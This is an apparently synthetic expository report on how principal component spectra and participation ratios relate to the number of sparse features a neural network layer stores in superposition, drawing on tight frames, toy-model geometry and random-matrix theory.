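# What principal component spectra show when sparse features are stored in superposition

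## What a principal component spectrum measures, and what superposition is

Principal component analysis (PCA) is a standard method for describing how data points spread out in space. It finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on until no dimensions are left. These directions are the principal components, and the variances along them, in descending order, form the spectrum. When researchers apply PCA to artificial neural networks or brains, each point is the state of a network layer or a group of recorded neurons at one moment, and each coordinate is the activity of one unit. If the spectrum has a few large values followed by very small ones, the activity stays close to a low-dimensional subspace.

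The superposition hypothesis complicates this reading. Under this hypothesis, a neural network layer with d units may represent many more than d separate properties of its input. Each property has its own direction, and the directions overlap. If the hypothesis is right, the number of properties, n, is a basic fact about a layer, but the layer's spectrum has only d entries.

### Features, sparsity and overlapping directions

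The usual mathematical model comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A feature is a property of the input whose value multiplies one fixed direction in activation space. Adding up all n features gives the activation vector:

x = W f = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ

Here x has d entries, f lists the n feature values for the current input, and the columns w₁, …, wₙ of the matrix W are the feature directions. Each direction has length one, so differences in strength between features appear only in f. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature and did not firmly commit to any, but the algebra below requires only the additive form. Activity that does not fit this form can go into a residual term, as it does in the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026). If the residual is independent of the features,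 its covariance adds to theirs.

A feature is sparse if it is nonzero on only a small fraction p of inputs. For example, most words in a text do not refer to Martin Luther King (an example from Elhage and colleagues), and most positions in an image do not contain a horizontal edge. A space of d dimensions holds at most d mutually perpendicular directions, so if there are more than d features, some of their directions must overlap (have a nonzero inner product). Reading off one feature then picks up a little of the others. If features are sparse enough that they are rarely active together, this interference is also rare. The space can also hold many directions that are almost perpendicular, since the number that fit grows exponentially with d.

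Superposition here means representing more features than there are dimensions. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) defines it more formally by two conditions. Every feature in the set must overlap with at least one other, and a single decoder must be able to recover every feature's value from x to within a chosen tolerance. These conditions do not require more features than dimensions, so n > d must be added as a separate condition.

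Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, two features on a single line. Each feature is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the two directions are +1 and −1, so x = f₁ − f₂. A decoder that assigns positive values to the first feature and negative values to the second makes a mistake only when both are active, which happens with probability p². It recovers a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, or about 99% when p is 0.01. A linear decoder recovers half, however sparse the features are. The spectrum is one number, 2p(1 − p), which a single feature of suitable size would also produce.

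Superposition produces "polysemantic" neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, but a rotation alone can produce them too. If two neurons each represent one feature and both feature directions are rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features. The directions are still perpendicular, and rotating them back restores the original arrangement. Shi and colleagues use this example to argue for defining superposition in terms of feature directions, whose inner products don't change under rotation. A code with one feature per neuron also has the same eigenvalues as its rotated version, so the spectrum cannot show whether individual neurons look interpretable.

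### From features to eigenvalues

The spectrum consists of the eigenvalues of the activation covariance matrix C, a d-by-d table of how each pair of units varies together. Write μ for the average activation. Since μ is W times the average of f, the deviation x − μ equals W(f − E[f]), and multiplying this deviation by its own transpose and averaging gives

C = W S Wᵀ

where S is the n-by-n covariance matrix of the feature values. All the cases that follow rest on this identity. If the features are uncorrelated, S has the variances s₁, …, sₙ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the identity becomes a sum:

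C = s₁w₁w₁ᵀ + s₂w₂w₂ᵀ + … + sₙwₙwₙᵀ

When features are uncorrelated, each one contributes to C its variance times the outer product of its direction with itself. Because the directions have unit length, the eigenvalues of C add up to s₁ + … + sₙ, however much the directions overlap. Correlations between overlapping features add cross terms that change this total. The overlaps affect how the total is divided among the components. For example, two uncorrelated features of variance 1 at an angle of 60 degrees give eigenvalues 1.5 and 0.5. The first principal component lies halfway between the two feature directions, so a principal component need not be a feature even with only two features in two dimensions.

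The identity includes only the variances and covariances of the feature values, so C omits other information about their distributions. Suppose a feature is active with probability p and, when active, equals +a or −a with equal chance. Its mean is zero and its variance is p a². A feature that is always active with size 1 therefore has the same variance as one that is active on 1% of inputs with size 10, and C does not distinguish them. For n uncorrelated features of this kind, the total variance is n p a², so a layer with ten times as many features, each a tenth as frequent, has the same total.

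### Summarising a spectrum in one number

Researchers often compress a spectrum into a single "dimensionality". The most common choice is the participation ratio, the squared sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares:

PR = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

If k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the participation ratio is k. Shrinking one of those k eigenvalues a little moves the ratio to between k − 1 and k. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) therefore describes it as a lower bound on the rank and "softer" than the rank. With r nonzero eigenvalues whose mean is m and whose standard deviation is v, the ratio equals r / (1 + v²/m²), which is the rank reduced according to how uneven the nonzero eigenvalues are. Neuroscientists have used the ratio for some time. *Stimuli reduce the dimensionality of cortical activity* (2015), for instance,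 applies it to firing rates in the taste cortex of alert rats.

Roy and Vetterli proposed a second summary, the effective rank, in *The Effective Rank* (2007). Dividing a matrix's singular values by their sum gives a probability distribution, and the effective rank is the exponential of that distribution's entropy. It lies between 1 and the ordinary rank, and equals the ordinary rank when all the nonzero singular values are equal.

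Published effective ranks can be hard to compare for two reasons. First, some papers use "effective rank" to mean the participation ratio. *Differential Functionalism* (2026), for example, treats the two terms as names for one formula. In this report, "effective rank" always means the entropy version. Second, the result depends on which matrix is used. The singular values of a covariance matrix are its eigenvalues, but those of the centred activation matrix, with one row per sample, are proportional to the square roots of those eigenvalues. Taking square roots brings the values closer together, so using the activation matrix, as *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) does, gives a higher effective rank.

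The table gives all three calculations for four dimensions and a total variance of 4. The eigenvalues in the middle row come from a worked example by Roy and Vetterli, a 4-by-4 matrix with a correlation parameter, set here to 0.5.

| Eigenvalues | Participation ratio | Effective rank, covariance matrix | Effective rank, activation matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2.25, 0.75, 0.75, 0.25 | 2.56 | 3.08 | 3.72 |
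| 3.88, 0.04, 0.04, 0.04 | 1.06 | 1.18 | 2.23 |

The ordinary rank is 4 in every row. The participation ratio responds most strongly to a dominant eigenvalue and never exceeds the effective rank of the same covariance matrix. None of these measures can exceed d, even when the layer stores more than d features.

### When the rank counts features

We can read the number of features from the spectrum in one case. If n is no larger than d, the feature directions are linearly independent, and no feature's value is a fixed linear function of the others, then C has exactly n nonzero eigenvalues. In practice, noise makes the remaining eigenvalues small rather than zero, and finding all n requires more than n samples because the covariance matrix of T centred samples has rank at most T − 1.

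When n exceeds d, the rank of C no longer gives the number of features. C is a d-by-d matrix and cannot have more than d nonzero eigenvalues, so a layer of 1,000 units can have a rank of 1,000 whether it stores 1,000 independent features or 50,000. Shi and colleagues note that conventional principal component, factor and independent component analyses likewise return at most as many directions as the layer has dimensions. Researchers therefore use methods with larger dictionaries, such as sparse autoencoders, to recover features in superposition.

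The rank of C can also be well below d when n is larger than d. It is at most the rank of S, so features that vary together in a few fixed patterns together occupy only a few dimensions. Prieto and colleagues study features of roughly this kind, the occurrence of particular words in text. They show that if the rank of S is at most d, a linear decoder can recover every feature exactly, even when n is larger than d.

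### Why the mean has to come out first

The covariance matrix C describes deviations from the mean, but software that works directly on the activation matrix does not always subtract the mean first. C equals the uncentred matrix of second moments minus μμᵀ, where μ is the mean activation (Honeine, 2014, *An eigenanalysis of data centering in machine learning*). Skipping the subtraction therefore adds a rank-one term to C, with size ‖μ‖² and direction μ.

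For features that take the values +a and −a equally often, μ is zero, so omitting centring changes nothing. Many plausible features are nonnegative, however, such as whether a passage mentions a dog. Suppose each of n independent features equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, that the true covariance spectrum is flat, and that the feature directions add up to a vector of squared length n, as independent random directions do on average. Each true eigenvalue is then n p(1 − p)/d, while ‖μ‖² is n p². With n = 10,000, d = 1,000 and p = 0.1, the true spectrum is 1,000 eigenvalues of 0.9. Without centring it becomes one eigenvalue of 100.9 and 999 of 0.9, and the participation ratio falls from 1,000 to about 91. The ratio of the extra term to each true eigenvalue is p d/(1 − p), which does not depend on n, so it cannot be used to estimate the number of features either.

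The artefact can vanish for nonnegative features if their directions cancel. For example, three directions in a plane at 120 degrees to one another sum to zero, so three equally frequent features along them leave the mean at the origin.

The rest of the spectrum affects how closely the first uncentred component follows the mean. In *PCA, SVD, and Centering of Data*, Kim and You (2023) derive a sufficient condition that compares ‖μ‖² with the gap between the largest and smallest covariance eigenvalues. When ‖μ‖² is large relative to that gap, the first component points almost exactly along the mean. With a flat spectrum the gap is zero, so the first component points along any nonzero mean. Papers also differ in their conventions. Prieto and colleagues write the feature covariance without subtracting the mean, and add in a footnote that the bias term of their linear model has the same effect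 as centring.

The first eigenvalue can be very large even when the activations have been centred. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, centred the activations of ten language models and still found between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers along the first component. They trace this to extremely large values in a few units. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, the share was 97%, which keeps the participation ratio below 1.07 regardless of the other eigenvalues.

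### What the spectrum leaves open

Suppose, then, that an observer has a correctly centred spectrum and nothing else. What can they conclude about n?

The same spectrum can arise with or without superposition. For example, four uncorrelated features along perpendicular directions, with variances 2.25, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.25, produce the spectrum in the middle row of the table without superposition. Any spectrum can be produced this way, by placing one feature along each principal component. But sixteen uncorrelated features, each with variance 0.25, can produce the same spectrum. Their directions come from the vector of square roots of the eigenvalues, (1.5, 0.87, 0.87, 0.5), divided by 2 so that it has length one, with all sixteen combinations of plus and minus signs. In the sum for C, the off-diagonal terms cancel and the diagonal terms add up to the four original eigenvalues. Keeping only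 the eight directions whose first entry is positive, and doubling the variances to 0.5, gives the same matrix. More generally, the Schur–Horn theorem guarantees that n uncorrelated features of equal variance can reproduce a given spectrum for any n at least as large as its rank.

Under the model x = Wf, the rank therefore sets a minimum for n, but the spectrum alone sets no maximum. Inferring more about n requires assumptions about how the directions are arranged, how strong the features are, and which features occur together. Whether reasonable assumptions of this kind make the spectrum informative about n depends on the case.

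## Symmetric packings of features, where the spectrum is exactly flat

The simplest case has uncorrelated features of equal variance and evenly spaced directions. Suppose a layer has two dimensions and three features, with directions 120 degrees apart. Each feature is active on 5% of inputs and, when active, equals +a or −a with equal chance, so its variance is 0.05a². The directions are (1, 0), (−1/2, √3/2) and (−1/2, −√3/2). Their squared first coordinates add up to 1 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 3/2, their squared second coordinates add up to 3/4 + 3/4 = 3/2, and the products of their first and second coordinates add up to zero. C is therefore 0.075a² times the identity matrix, and both eigenvalues are 0.075a².

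Suppose the layer instead has five features, with directions 72 degrees apart, and each is active on 3% of inputs at the same size a. The total variance is 5 × 0.03a² = 0.15a², the same as before, and it again divides equally between the two dimensions, so both eigenvalues are 0.075a². The two covariance matrices are identical, so C alone is not enough to determine whether the layer has three features or five.

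For both the triangle and the pentagon, about 86% of inputs activate no feature. When exactly one feature is active, the activation vector lands on one of six evenly spaced points on a circle of radius a for the triangle, and on one of ten for the pentagon. This difference would be visible in a scatter plot and affects some fourth-order statistics, but it does not affect the covariance.

Any regular polygon with k ≥ 3 corners behaves the same way. The squared first coordinate of a direction at angle θ is (1 + cos 2θ)/2, and the cosine terms sum to zero around the polygon. Fifteen features each active on 1% of inputs, or 150 each active on 0.1%, would also give two eigenvalues of 0.075a².

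### Tight frames

These polygons are examples of tight frames. A set of n unit-length directions in d dimensions is a tight frame if

w₁w₁ᵀ + w₂w₂ᵀ + … + wₙwₙᵀ = (n/d) I

where I is the identity matrix. The constant has to be n/d because each outer product has trace 1 and the identity has trace d. If every feature has variance s and the features are uncorrelated, then C = (ns/d) I. All d eigenvalues equal ns/d and the participation ratio is d. The number of features enters only through the total variance, ns.

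A tight frame of n unit-length directions exists in d dimensions for every n ≥ d, as Fickus, Marks and Poteet (2014) point out in *A generalized Schur-Horn theorem and optimal frame completions*.

There is also reason to expect a network that keeps interference low to form something close to a tight frame. The frame potential is the sum of the squared overlaps (wᵢ·wⱼ)² over all i and j, including i = j. It equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues of the matrix on the left of the equation above. Those eigenvalues always add up to n, so the sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal. Tight frames therefore have the smallest frame potential possible for n directions in d dimensions, which is n²/d. The average squared overlap between two different features in a tight frame is (n − d)/(d(n − 1)), which is 1/4 for the triangle and 3/8 for the pentagon. If a network's features are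 equally strong and uncorrelated, reducing their average squared overlap makes the spectrum flatter, whatever the number of features.

### What a trained toy model learns

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to find out which arrangements gradient descent produces. They generated synthetic feature values f₁, …, fₙ, each of which is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1. The network compresses these n values into d numbers, x = Wf, and then tries to rebuild them:

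f′ = ReLU(Wᵀx + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is a learned offset for each feature. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the average of

L = Σᵢ Iᵢ (fᵢ − fᵢ′)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. The columns of W can have any length here. A feature that the network represents has a column of length close to one, and a feature that it drops has a column close to zero.

Without the ReLU, the loss behaves roughly like a sum of two terms:

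Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

Representing more features lowers the first sum, but letting them overlap raises the second. In a linear network, overlap never reduces the total, so the network keeps the d most important features at right angles to each other and drops the rest, much as PCA keeps the leading components.

The ReLU changes this when features are sparse. If p is small, most inputs that activate anything activate a single feature. When feature i is active with value 1, the interference term becomes Σⱼ≠ᵢ Iⱼ ReLU(wᵢ·wⱼ + bⱼ)². A negative overlap now adds nothing to this term, because the ReLU sets the result to zero, and a slightly negative bⱼ also removes the effect of small positive overlaps. Two features can therefore point in opposite directions without interfering when only one is active. Inputs with several active features still cause errors, which is why dense features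 do not end up in superposition.

In one experiment, a network had two dimensions to represent five features of decreasing importance. When the features were dense, it represented the two most important at right angles. When each feature was zero on 80% of inputs, it represented the four most important as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it represented all five as a pentagon. If we idealise these arrangements by giving the represented features equal variance s and unit length, the two eigenvalues are both s in the dense case, both 2s for the pairs and both 5s/2 for the pentagon. The participation ratio therefore stays at 2 as the number of represented features rises from two to five.

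With 400 equally important and equally sparse features in 30 dimensions, Elhage and colleagues measured how much of a dimension each feature occupies:

Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

A feature with a dimension to itself has Dᵢ = 1, and each member of an opposite pair has Dᵢ = 1/2. As the sparsity varied, the values clustered at a few fractions: 3/4 for tetrahedra, 2/3 for triangles, 1/2 for opposite pairs, 2/5 for pentagons and 3/8 for square antiprisms (like a cube with one face twisted 45 degrees). Each fraction is the number of dimensions a shape occupies divided by its number of corners.

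The network built larger arrangements by placing small shapes in perpendicular subspaces. For example, five features in three dimensions can form a triangular bipyramid, made of a triangle and an opposite pair along the remaining axis. The three features in the triangle have Dᵢ = 2/3 and the two in the pair have Dᵢ = 1/2, rather than all five having 3/5.

Elhage and colleagues thought the geometry seemed "too elegant to be true" and suspected that it was at least partly peculiar to their toy model. The geometry also depends on the features being alike. They started with five features arranged in a pentagon, each active on 5% of inputs. When they made one feature rarer, the other four moved towards it. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best arrangement switched to two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions and the rare feature dropped. Correlations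 between features also change the arrangements.

### The frame operator

Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, explain these shapes through the eigenvalues of the frame operator,

F = WWᵀ = w₁w₁ᵀ + w₂w₂ᵀ + … + wₙwₙᵀ

F is C with every variance set to one. Renumbering the features leaves F unchanged but shuffles the entries of WᵀW, the n-by-n table of overlaps that researchers inspect more often. F and WᵀW have the same nonzero eigenvalues.

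Their main example has five features in three dimensions. "Rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle in a plane, and "heads" and "tails" point in opposite directions along the axis perpendicular to it. The frame operator has two eigenvalues of 3/2 in the plane, where three features share two dimensions, and one eigenvalue of 2 along the axis, where two features share one dimension. For unit-length features, the reciprocal of each eigenvalue is the share of a dimension that each feature in that subspace occupies, which is 2/3 in the plane and 1/2 along the axis.

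Their central theorem states that if the network uses its capacity fully, meaning that the Dᵢ add up to d and W has rank d, then every feature direction is an eigenvector of F. The proof compares Dᵢ with the leverage score ℓᵢ = wᵢᵀF⁻¹wᵢ. The leverage scores add up to d because their sum is the trace of F⁻¹F. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives Dᵢ ≤ ℓᵢ, with equality only if wᵢ is an eigenvector of F. Since the Dᵢ also add up to d, equality must hold for every feature.

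Eigenvectors of F with different eigenvalues are perpendicular, so the features split into groups that do not interfere with one another. Within the subspace of one group, only that group's outer products contribute to F, and F acts as a multiple of the identity. Each group is therefore a tight frame for its own subspace, but the whole set is not necessarily a tight frame. If the features have unit length, the spectrum of F is flat overall only if every group has the same number of features per dimension.

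Ivanov and colleagues tested the capacity assumption in 3,200 training runs with 1,024 features, 16 to 512 dimensions, and sparsity from 0 to 99%. Within each run, all features had equal importance and sparsity. The sum of the Dᵢ was close to d, with a small shortfall at high sparsity, where a few features spread across several eigenspaces. They also prove an approximate version of the theorem. If the shortfall is small, features that spread across several eigenspaces can carry only a small part of the total leverage. They acknowledge that they verified full use of capacity only in toy models.

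The evidence from these runs is also uneven. A sum close to d indicates an orderly arrangement only when n is not far above d, because independent random unit directions also come close to d when n is much larger. Their sum is about nd/(n + d − 1). For 1,024 features, this is about 99% of the maximum in 16 dimensions but only about two-thirds in 512 dimensions.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) reproduces the toy model and may show a less orderly packing. With 160 features in 20 dimensions and 99% sparsity, Bal found that every feature overlapped slightly with very many others, with Dᵢ of about 0.08 and an average squared length of 1.40. Bal's formula for Dᵢ omits one factor of ‖wᵢ‖². Restoring it gives about 0.11, which is roughly the value for random directions, while an exact tight frame would give 0.125. The result comes from three training runs in one setting,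 but it suggests that very sparse features may settle into a nearly random packing instead of neat polygons.

### Why the covariance does not give features per dimension

When the feature directions have unit length, the trace of F equals n, the number of features. But computing F requires knowing those directions, so the features have already been counted. In the toy model, the experimenters chose the features and can read their directions from the columns of W. Nobody has a list of the features in a language model or a brain. Researchers can form WWᵀ from any weight matrix, but its columns need not be feature directions. They would first have to estimate the directions with something like a sparse autoencoder, and the resulting count would depend on that method.

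Researchers can measure C without knowing the feature directions, but C weights each feature's outer product by that feature's variance. In the toy model with identical features, every variance is p/3 − p²/4, so C is F multiplied by that number and would keep the 3:3:4 pattern of the rock-paper-scissors and coin example. If the variances are unknown, they may differ between features in a way that removes the pattern. Suppose the hand-game features are active on 4% of inputs and the coin features on 3%, with values +a and −a. The eigenvalues of C are then 0.04a² × 3/2 = 0.06a² in the plane and 0.03a² × 2 = 0.06a² along the axis. This spectrum is exactly flat, and three perpendicular features, each active on 6% of inputs with the same values, would also produce it.

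The table extends this comparison to the other shapes from the toy model. The last column gives the activation rate at which each shape contributes eigenvalues of 0.06a² to C. (The antiprism has to have the right height to be a tight frame.)

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Eigenvalue of F | Activation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single feature | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6% |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 4/3 | 4.5% |
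| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 3/2 | 4% |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3% |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 5/2 | 2.4% |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 8/3 | 2.25% |

A layer could combine any of these shapes in perpendicular subspaces, at these rates, and its spectrum would be flat. If we knew that all features had the same variance, s, and knew what s was, we could divide the total variance by s to get n, but we can't determine s from the spectrum.

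Even F does not fully determine the geometry. Ivanov and colleagues note that the cube and the square antiprism both place eight features in three dimensions, so both have eigenvalues of 8/3.

### Any covariance matrix fits any sufficiently large number of features

The ambiguity also arises when the spectrum is not flat. A set of n uncorrelated features of equal variance can reproduce any spectrum of rank r, as long as n is at least r. A short construction proves this, and it matches the whole covariance matrix C as well as its eigenvalues.

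Divide the total variance by n and call the result s. This is the variance each feature must have. Start with r vectors along the principal components, whose squared lengths are the nonzero eigenvalues, and add n − r vectors of length zero. The outer products of these n vectors add up to C, but their lengths are unequal. Unless all the squared lengths already equal s, one vector u is too long and another vector v is too short. Replace them with

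u′ = cos θ · u − sin θ · v
v′ = sin θ · u + cos θ · v

The cross terms cancel, so u′u′ᵀ + v′v′ᵀ = uuᵀ + vvᵀ and the total is still C. As θ goes from 0 to 90 degrees, the squared length of u′ changes continuously from that of u to that of v, so at some angle it equals s. We choose that angle, set u′ aside, and repeat with the remaining vectors. Each step gives at least one more vector squared length s, so after at most n − 1 steps all of them have it. Dividing each by √s gives the n unit-length feature directions.

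This is the equal-variance case of the Schur–Horn theorem, a classical result about which diagonals a matrix with given eigenvalues can have. In the form Fickus and colleagues use, the theorem also covers features of unequal variance. Uncorrelated features with given variances can produce a given set of eigenvalues if and only if the two totals agree and, for every j, the j largest variances sum to no more than the j largest eigenvalues. Equal variances always meet this condition. *The Schur-Horn theorem for operators and frames with prescribed norms*, by Antezana, Massey and colleagues, connects the theorem to the related problem of matching a whole matrix and not only its eigenvalues. In finite dimensions, a rotation turns a solution to one problem into a solution to the other.

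If the features are uncorrelated, the spectrum therefore constrains them somewhat. No feature can have a variance above the first eigenvalue, and the variances of the two strongest features cannot add up to more than the sum of the first two eigenvalues. These inequalities do not put an upper limit on n.

A layer with one feature along each principal component can have the same covariance matrix C, so the spectrum alone cannot establish that a layer uses superposition. These features need not be sparse. If they are d independent Gaussian variables, each scaled by the square root of an eigenvalue, every component with a nonzero eigenvalue is active on every input. If the spectrum is also flat, the Gaussian distribution has no preferred directions.

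### Can the overlaps stay small?

The proof controls the lengths of the vectors but not the angles between them, so a set of features with very large overlaps might match C and still be useless to a network. For a two-dimensional example, suppose C has eigenvalues 2 and 1 and we want three features of variance 1. The procedure starts with (√2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). It leaves (0, 1) alone and mixes the other two, which gives two features along the same line. No decoder can separate those two for every combination of values. The directions (1, 0), (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) also match C and overlap less. Their largest overlap is 0.71, which is the smallest possible for three features of variance 1 with this C.

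The spectrum determines the average squared overlap between features. For n uncorrelated features of equal variance s, the eigenvalues of C add up to ns, and their squares add up to s² times the sum of all the (wᵢ·wⱼ)². Dividing the second sum by the square of the first shows that the average squared overlap, over all n² pairs including each feature with itself, is exactly 1/PR, where PR is the participation ratio, regardless of n. If the participation ratio is 1,000, a typical overlap is about 0.03, whether the layer stores 5,000 features or 5 million.

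The average does little to limit the largest overlap, since two identical copies of a perpendicular set also form a tight frame. In many dimensions, though, it is easy to get a flat spectrum while keeping every overlap fairly small. One way is to combine 50 randomly rotated sets of 1,000 perpendicular directions in a 1,000-dimensional space. The outer products of each set add up to the identity, so the 50,000 directions together form an exact tight frame. A standard bound on the overlap of random directions shows that, with probability above 99%, no two of them overlap by more than 0.23.

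Suppose each of these 50,000 features is active on 0.02% of inputs, with value +a or −a. About ten are active at a time, and every eigenvalue of C is 0.01a². When we read one feature by taking the inner product of x with its direction, interference from the others has a standard deviation of about 0.1a, so an active feature stands out clearly. A layer with 1,000 perpendicular features, each active on 1% of inputs, has the same covariance matrix and also has about ten features active at a time. The objection therefore fails for flat spectra of this size, because fifty times as many features can give the same spectrum and remain readable.

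The spectrum is more informative about the features when it is steep. In the middle layers of GPT-2, where Delisle and Tan's figures imply a participation ratio below 1.07, uncorrelated features of equal variance would need an average squared overlap above 0.93, making them almost parallel and hard to distinguish. This is good evidence against equal, uncorrelated features in those layers, but not against a large number of features. A single very strong feature could account for the first component, while thousands of weaker ones form a packing with a flat spectrum in the remaining dimensions.

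## Randomly directed features of equal strength

The exactly flat spectra so far came from carefully arranged directions. Suppose instead that each of the n features points in an independent, uniformly random direction in the d-dimensional space. The features are still uncorrelated, each with variance s. Bal's toy networks may have come close to this arrangement when their features were very sparse. Random directions make the spectrum slightly uneven, by an amount that depends on n. The spectrum therefore contains information about the number of features, but this information becomes harder to use as n grows.

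### Why random directions average out

Feature i contributes a variance of s(wᵢ·u)² along a unit vector u chosen before the features are drawn. The average of (wᵢ·u)² is 1/d, because the squared overlaps of wᵢ with any d perpendicular directions add up to one and wᵢ is equally likely to point in any direction. Most features are nearly perpendicular to u and contribute very little, while a few lie closer to it and contribute much more, but these differences largely cancel over many features. The total variance along u has a mean of ns/d and a standard deviation of about √(2/n) times that mean, which is 0.45% for 100,000 features. The same is true of any other direction fixed in advance, and a covariance matrix with equal variance along every direction is a multiple of the identity.

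The first and last principal components are the directions with the most and least variance for the particular set of features. A high-dimensional space has many directions to choose from, so the variance along these two differs from the mean by much more than the variance along a typical direction does. For n features in d dimensions, the difference is a fraction of roughly 2√(d/n) of the mean, or about 20% for 100,000 features in 1,000 dimensions.

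### The Marchenko-Pastur law

The sum s(w₁w₁ᵀ + … + wₙwₙᵀ) has the same form as a covariance matrix estimated from n random data points, with the layer's random feature directions in place of the data points. Marchenko and Pastur worked out the eigenvalues of such matrices in 1967. Statisticians usually apply their result to find how far an estimated covariance is from the true one.

Scale C so that its mean eigenvalue is 1, and let d and n grow with d/n fixed at a value no greater than 1. The share of eigenvalues near λ then approaches the density

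f(λ) = √((λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)) / (2π(d/n)λ), with λ₋ = (1 − √(d/n))² and λ₊ = (1 + √(d/n))²

The density is zero outside these edges. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, point out that the law by itself allows a vanishing share of eigenvalues to fall outside the edges, although further results show that none do in the limit. Strong enough correlated features can push an eigenvalue past the upper edge. The table gives the edges for four ratios of features to dimensions.

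| Number of features | Lower edge | Upper edge |
|---|---|---|
| 2d | 0.09 | 2.91 |
| 10d | 0.47 | 1.73 |
| 100d | 0.81 | 1.21 |
| 1000d | 0.94 | 1.06 |

Bandeira and colleagues illustrate the first row with 1,000 samples from a 500-dimensional Gaussian distribution that has the same variance in every direction. They warn that someone who saw only the sample spectrum, where some eigenvalues are far above 1 and others far below, might think the data had low-dimensional structure. A layer with 1,000 random features in 500 dimensions has the same spectrum, but there the unevenness is in the layer's true covariance, so collecting more activations does not remove it.

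The law also requires each unit to take part in many features. *Local Laws for Sparse Sample Covariance Matrices without the truncation condition* (2022) proves the law, away from the edges of the spectrum, for random matrices made up mostly of zeros, if the expected number of nonzero entries per row grows faster than a power of the logarithm of the matrix size. If that number stays finite, the density differs substantially from the Marchenko-Pastur law and can have tails, according to *Statistical Mechanics of Random Matrices* (2026). In an extreme example, each feature lies along a single randomly chosen unit. C is then diagonal, and each eigenvalue is proportional to the number of features on that unit. With n = 2d, about 14% of the units have no features and therefore eigenvalues of zero, while a few have six or more features and eigenvalues of at least 3. The standard deviation of the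 eigenvalues is still √(d/n), as under the Marchenko-Pastur law.

### Estimating n from the participation ratio

Because the standard deviation is the same in both examples, so is the participation ratio. We can also get the ratio from the overlaps, since 1/PR is the average squared overlap over all n² pairs, as in the previous section. The n pairs of a feature with itself each contribute 1, and the other n(n − 1) average 1/d. Therefore

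PR ≈ n² / (n + n(n − 1)/d) = nd/(n + d − 1) ≈ nd/(n + d)

or, equivalently, 1/PR ≈ 1/d + 1/n. A tight frame has 1/PR = 1/d, so random placement adds the term 1/n. Solving for n gives

n ≈ d · PR/(d − PR)

When n is much larger than d, the denominator is the difference between two nearly equal numbers. A small relative error in the participation ratio becomes about 1 + n/d times as large in the estimate of n. The next table shows how a 1% error affects the estimate.

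| True number of features | Participation ratio | Estimate if the ratio is 1% too low | Estimate if the ratio is 1% too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2d | 0.67d | 1.94d | 2.06d |
| 10d | 0.91d | 9.0d | 11.2d |
| 100d | 0.990d | 49.5d | none |
| 1000d | 0.999d | 90d | none |

In the last two rows, a 1% overestimate puts the ratio at d or above, a value that no finite number of random features can produce. With a 1% margin of error, an observer could distinguish 2d features from 10d but not 100d from 1000d.

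The chance arrangement of the directions does not cause this difficulty, because there are so many pairs of features that their average squared overlap is very predictable. An observer who knew C exactly, and knew that the features were equally strong, uncorrelated and randomly directed, could calculate n from the participation ratio with a typical relative error of only 2/d. For a layer of 1,000 units this is 0.2%, even if n is a million.

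The estimate is fragile because it depends on n being the only cause of any departure from flatness. For example, in a space of d = 1,000 dimensions, 100,000 randomly directed features of equal variance have a participation ratio of 0.990d. So do 1,000 perpendicular features whose variances have a standard deviation of 10% of the mean.

### Evidence that spectra do reveal the number of features

The best argument for counting features from second-order statistics comes from Fleig and Nemenman (2021), in *Statistical properties of large data sets with linear latent features*. They studied data in which d recorded variables depend on n hidden ("latent") features, observed T times:

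X = UV + σR

U is a T-by-n matrix of feature values, V is an n-by-d matrix of each feature's weight on each variable, and R is noise. All the entries are independent Gaussians. This is the model of random features described above, except that it includes noise and the feature directions vary slightly in length.

Fleig and Nemenman first derived the distribution of correlations between pairs of variables. With no noise and many observations, the correlation between two variables equals the correlation between their two lists of n random weights, one per feature. It follows a symmetric Beta distribution between −1 and 1, with shape parameter (n − 1)/2 and variance 1/n. With two features, the correlations cluster near −1 and 1. With four, they form a broad hump around zero, and with 30 they are close to a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.18. Simulations with 80 variables and 2,048 observations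 matched these curves, so one can infer n from the shape of the distribution when n is small.

They also derived the density of the eigenvalues. Without noise, d − n eigenvalues are zero. If each variable has variance 1 and there are many observations, the other n lie between (1 − √(d/n))² and (1 + √(d/n))², the same formula as for the edges above but with n smaller than d. In one of their examples, with 300 variables and 27 features, the nonzero eigenvalues run from about 5.4 to 18.8, so moderate noise leaves a clear gap below them, and an observer can count the eigenvalues above the gap. In another, with 300 variables and 270 features, they run from 0.003 to 4.2, and the lower end of this range merges with the noise.

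Even without a gap, latent features distort the eigenvalue density that noise alone would produce. Fleig and Nemenman argue that this distortion is enough to estimate n roughly. They also criticise the common practice of discarding every eigenvalue below the upper Marchenko-Pastur edge for pure noise. When features account for part of the variance, the noise eigenvalues shift downwards, so this cutoff can discard real features.

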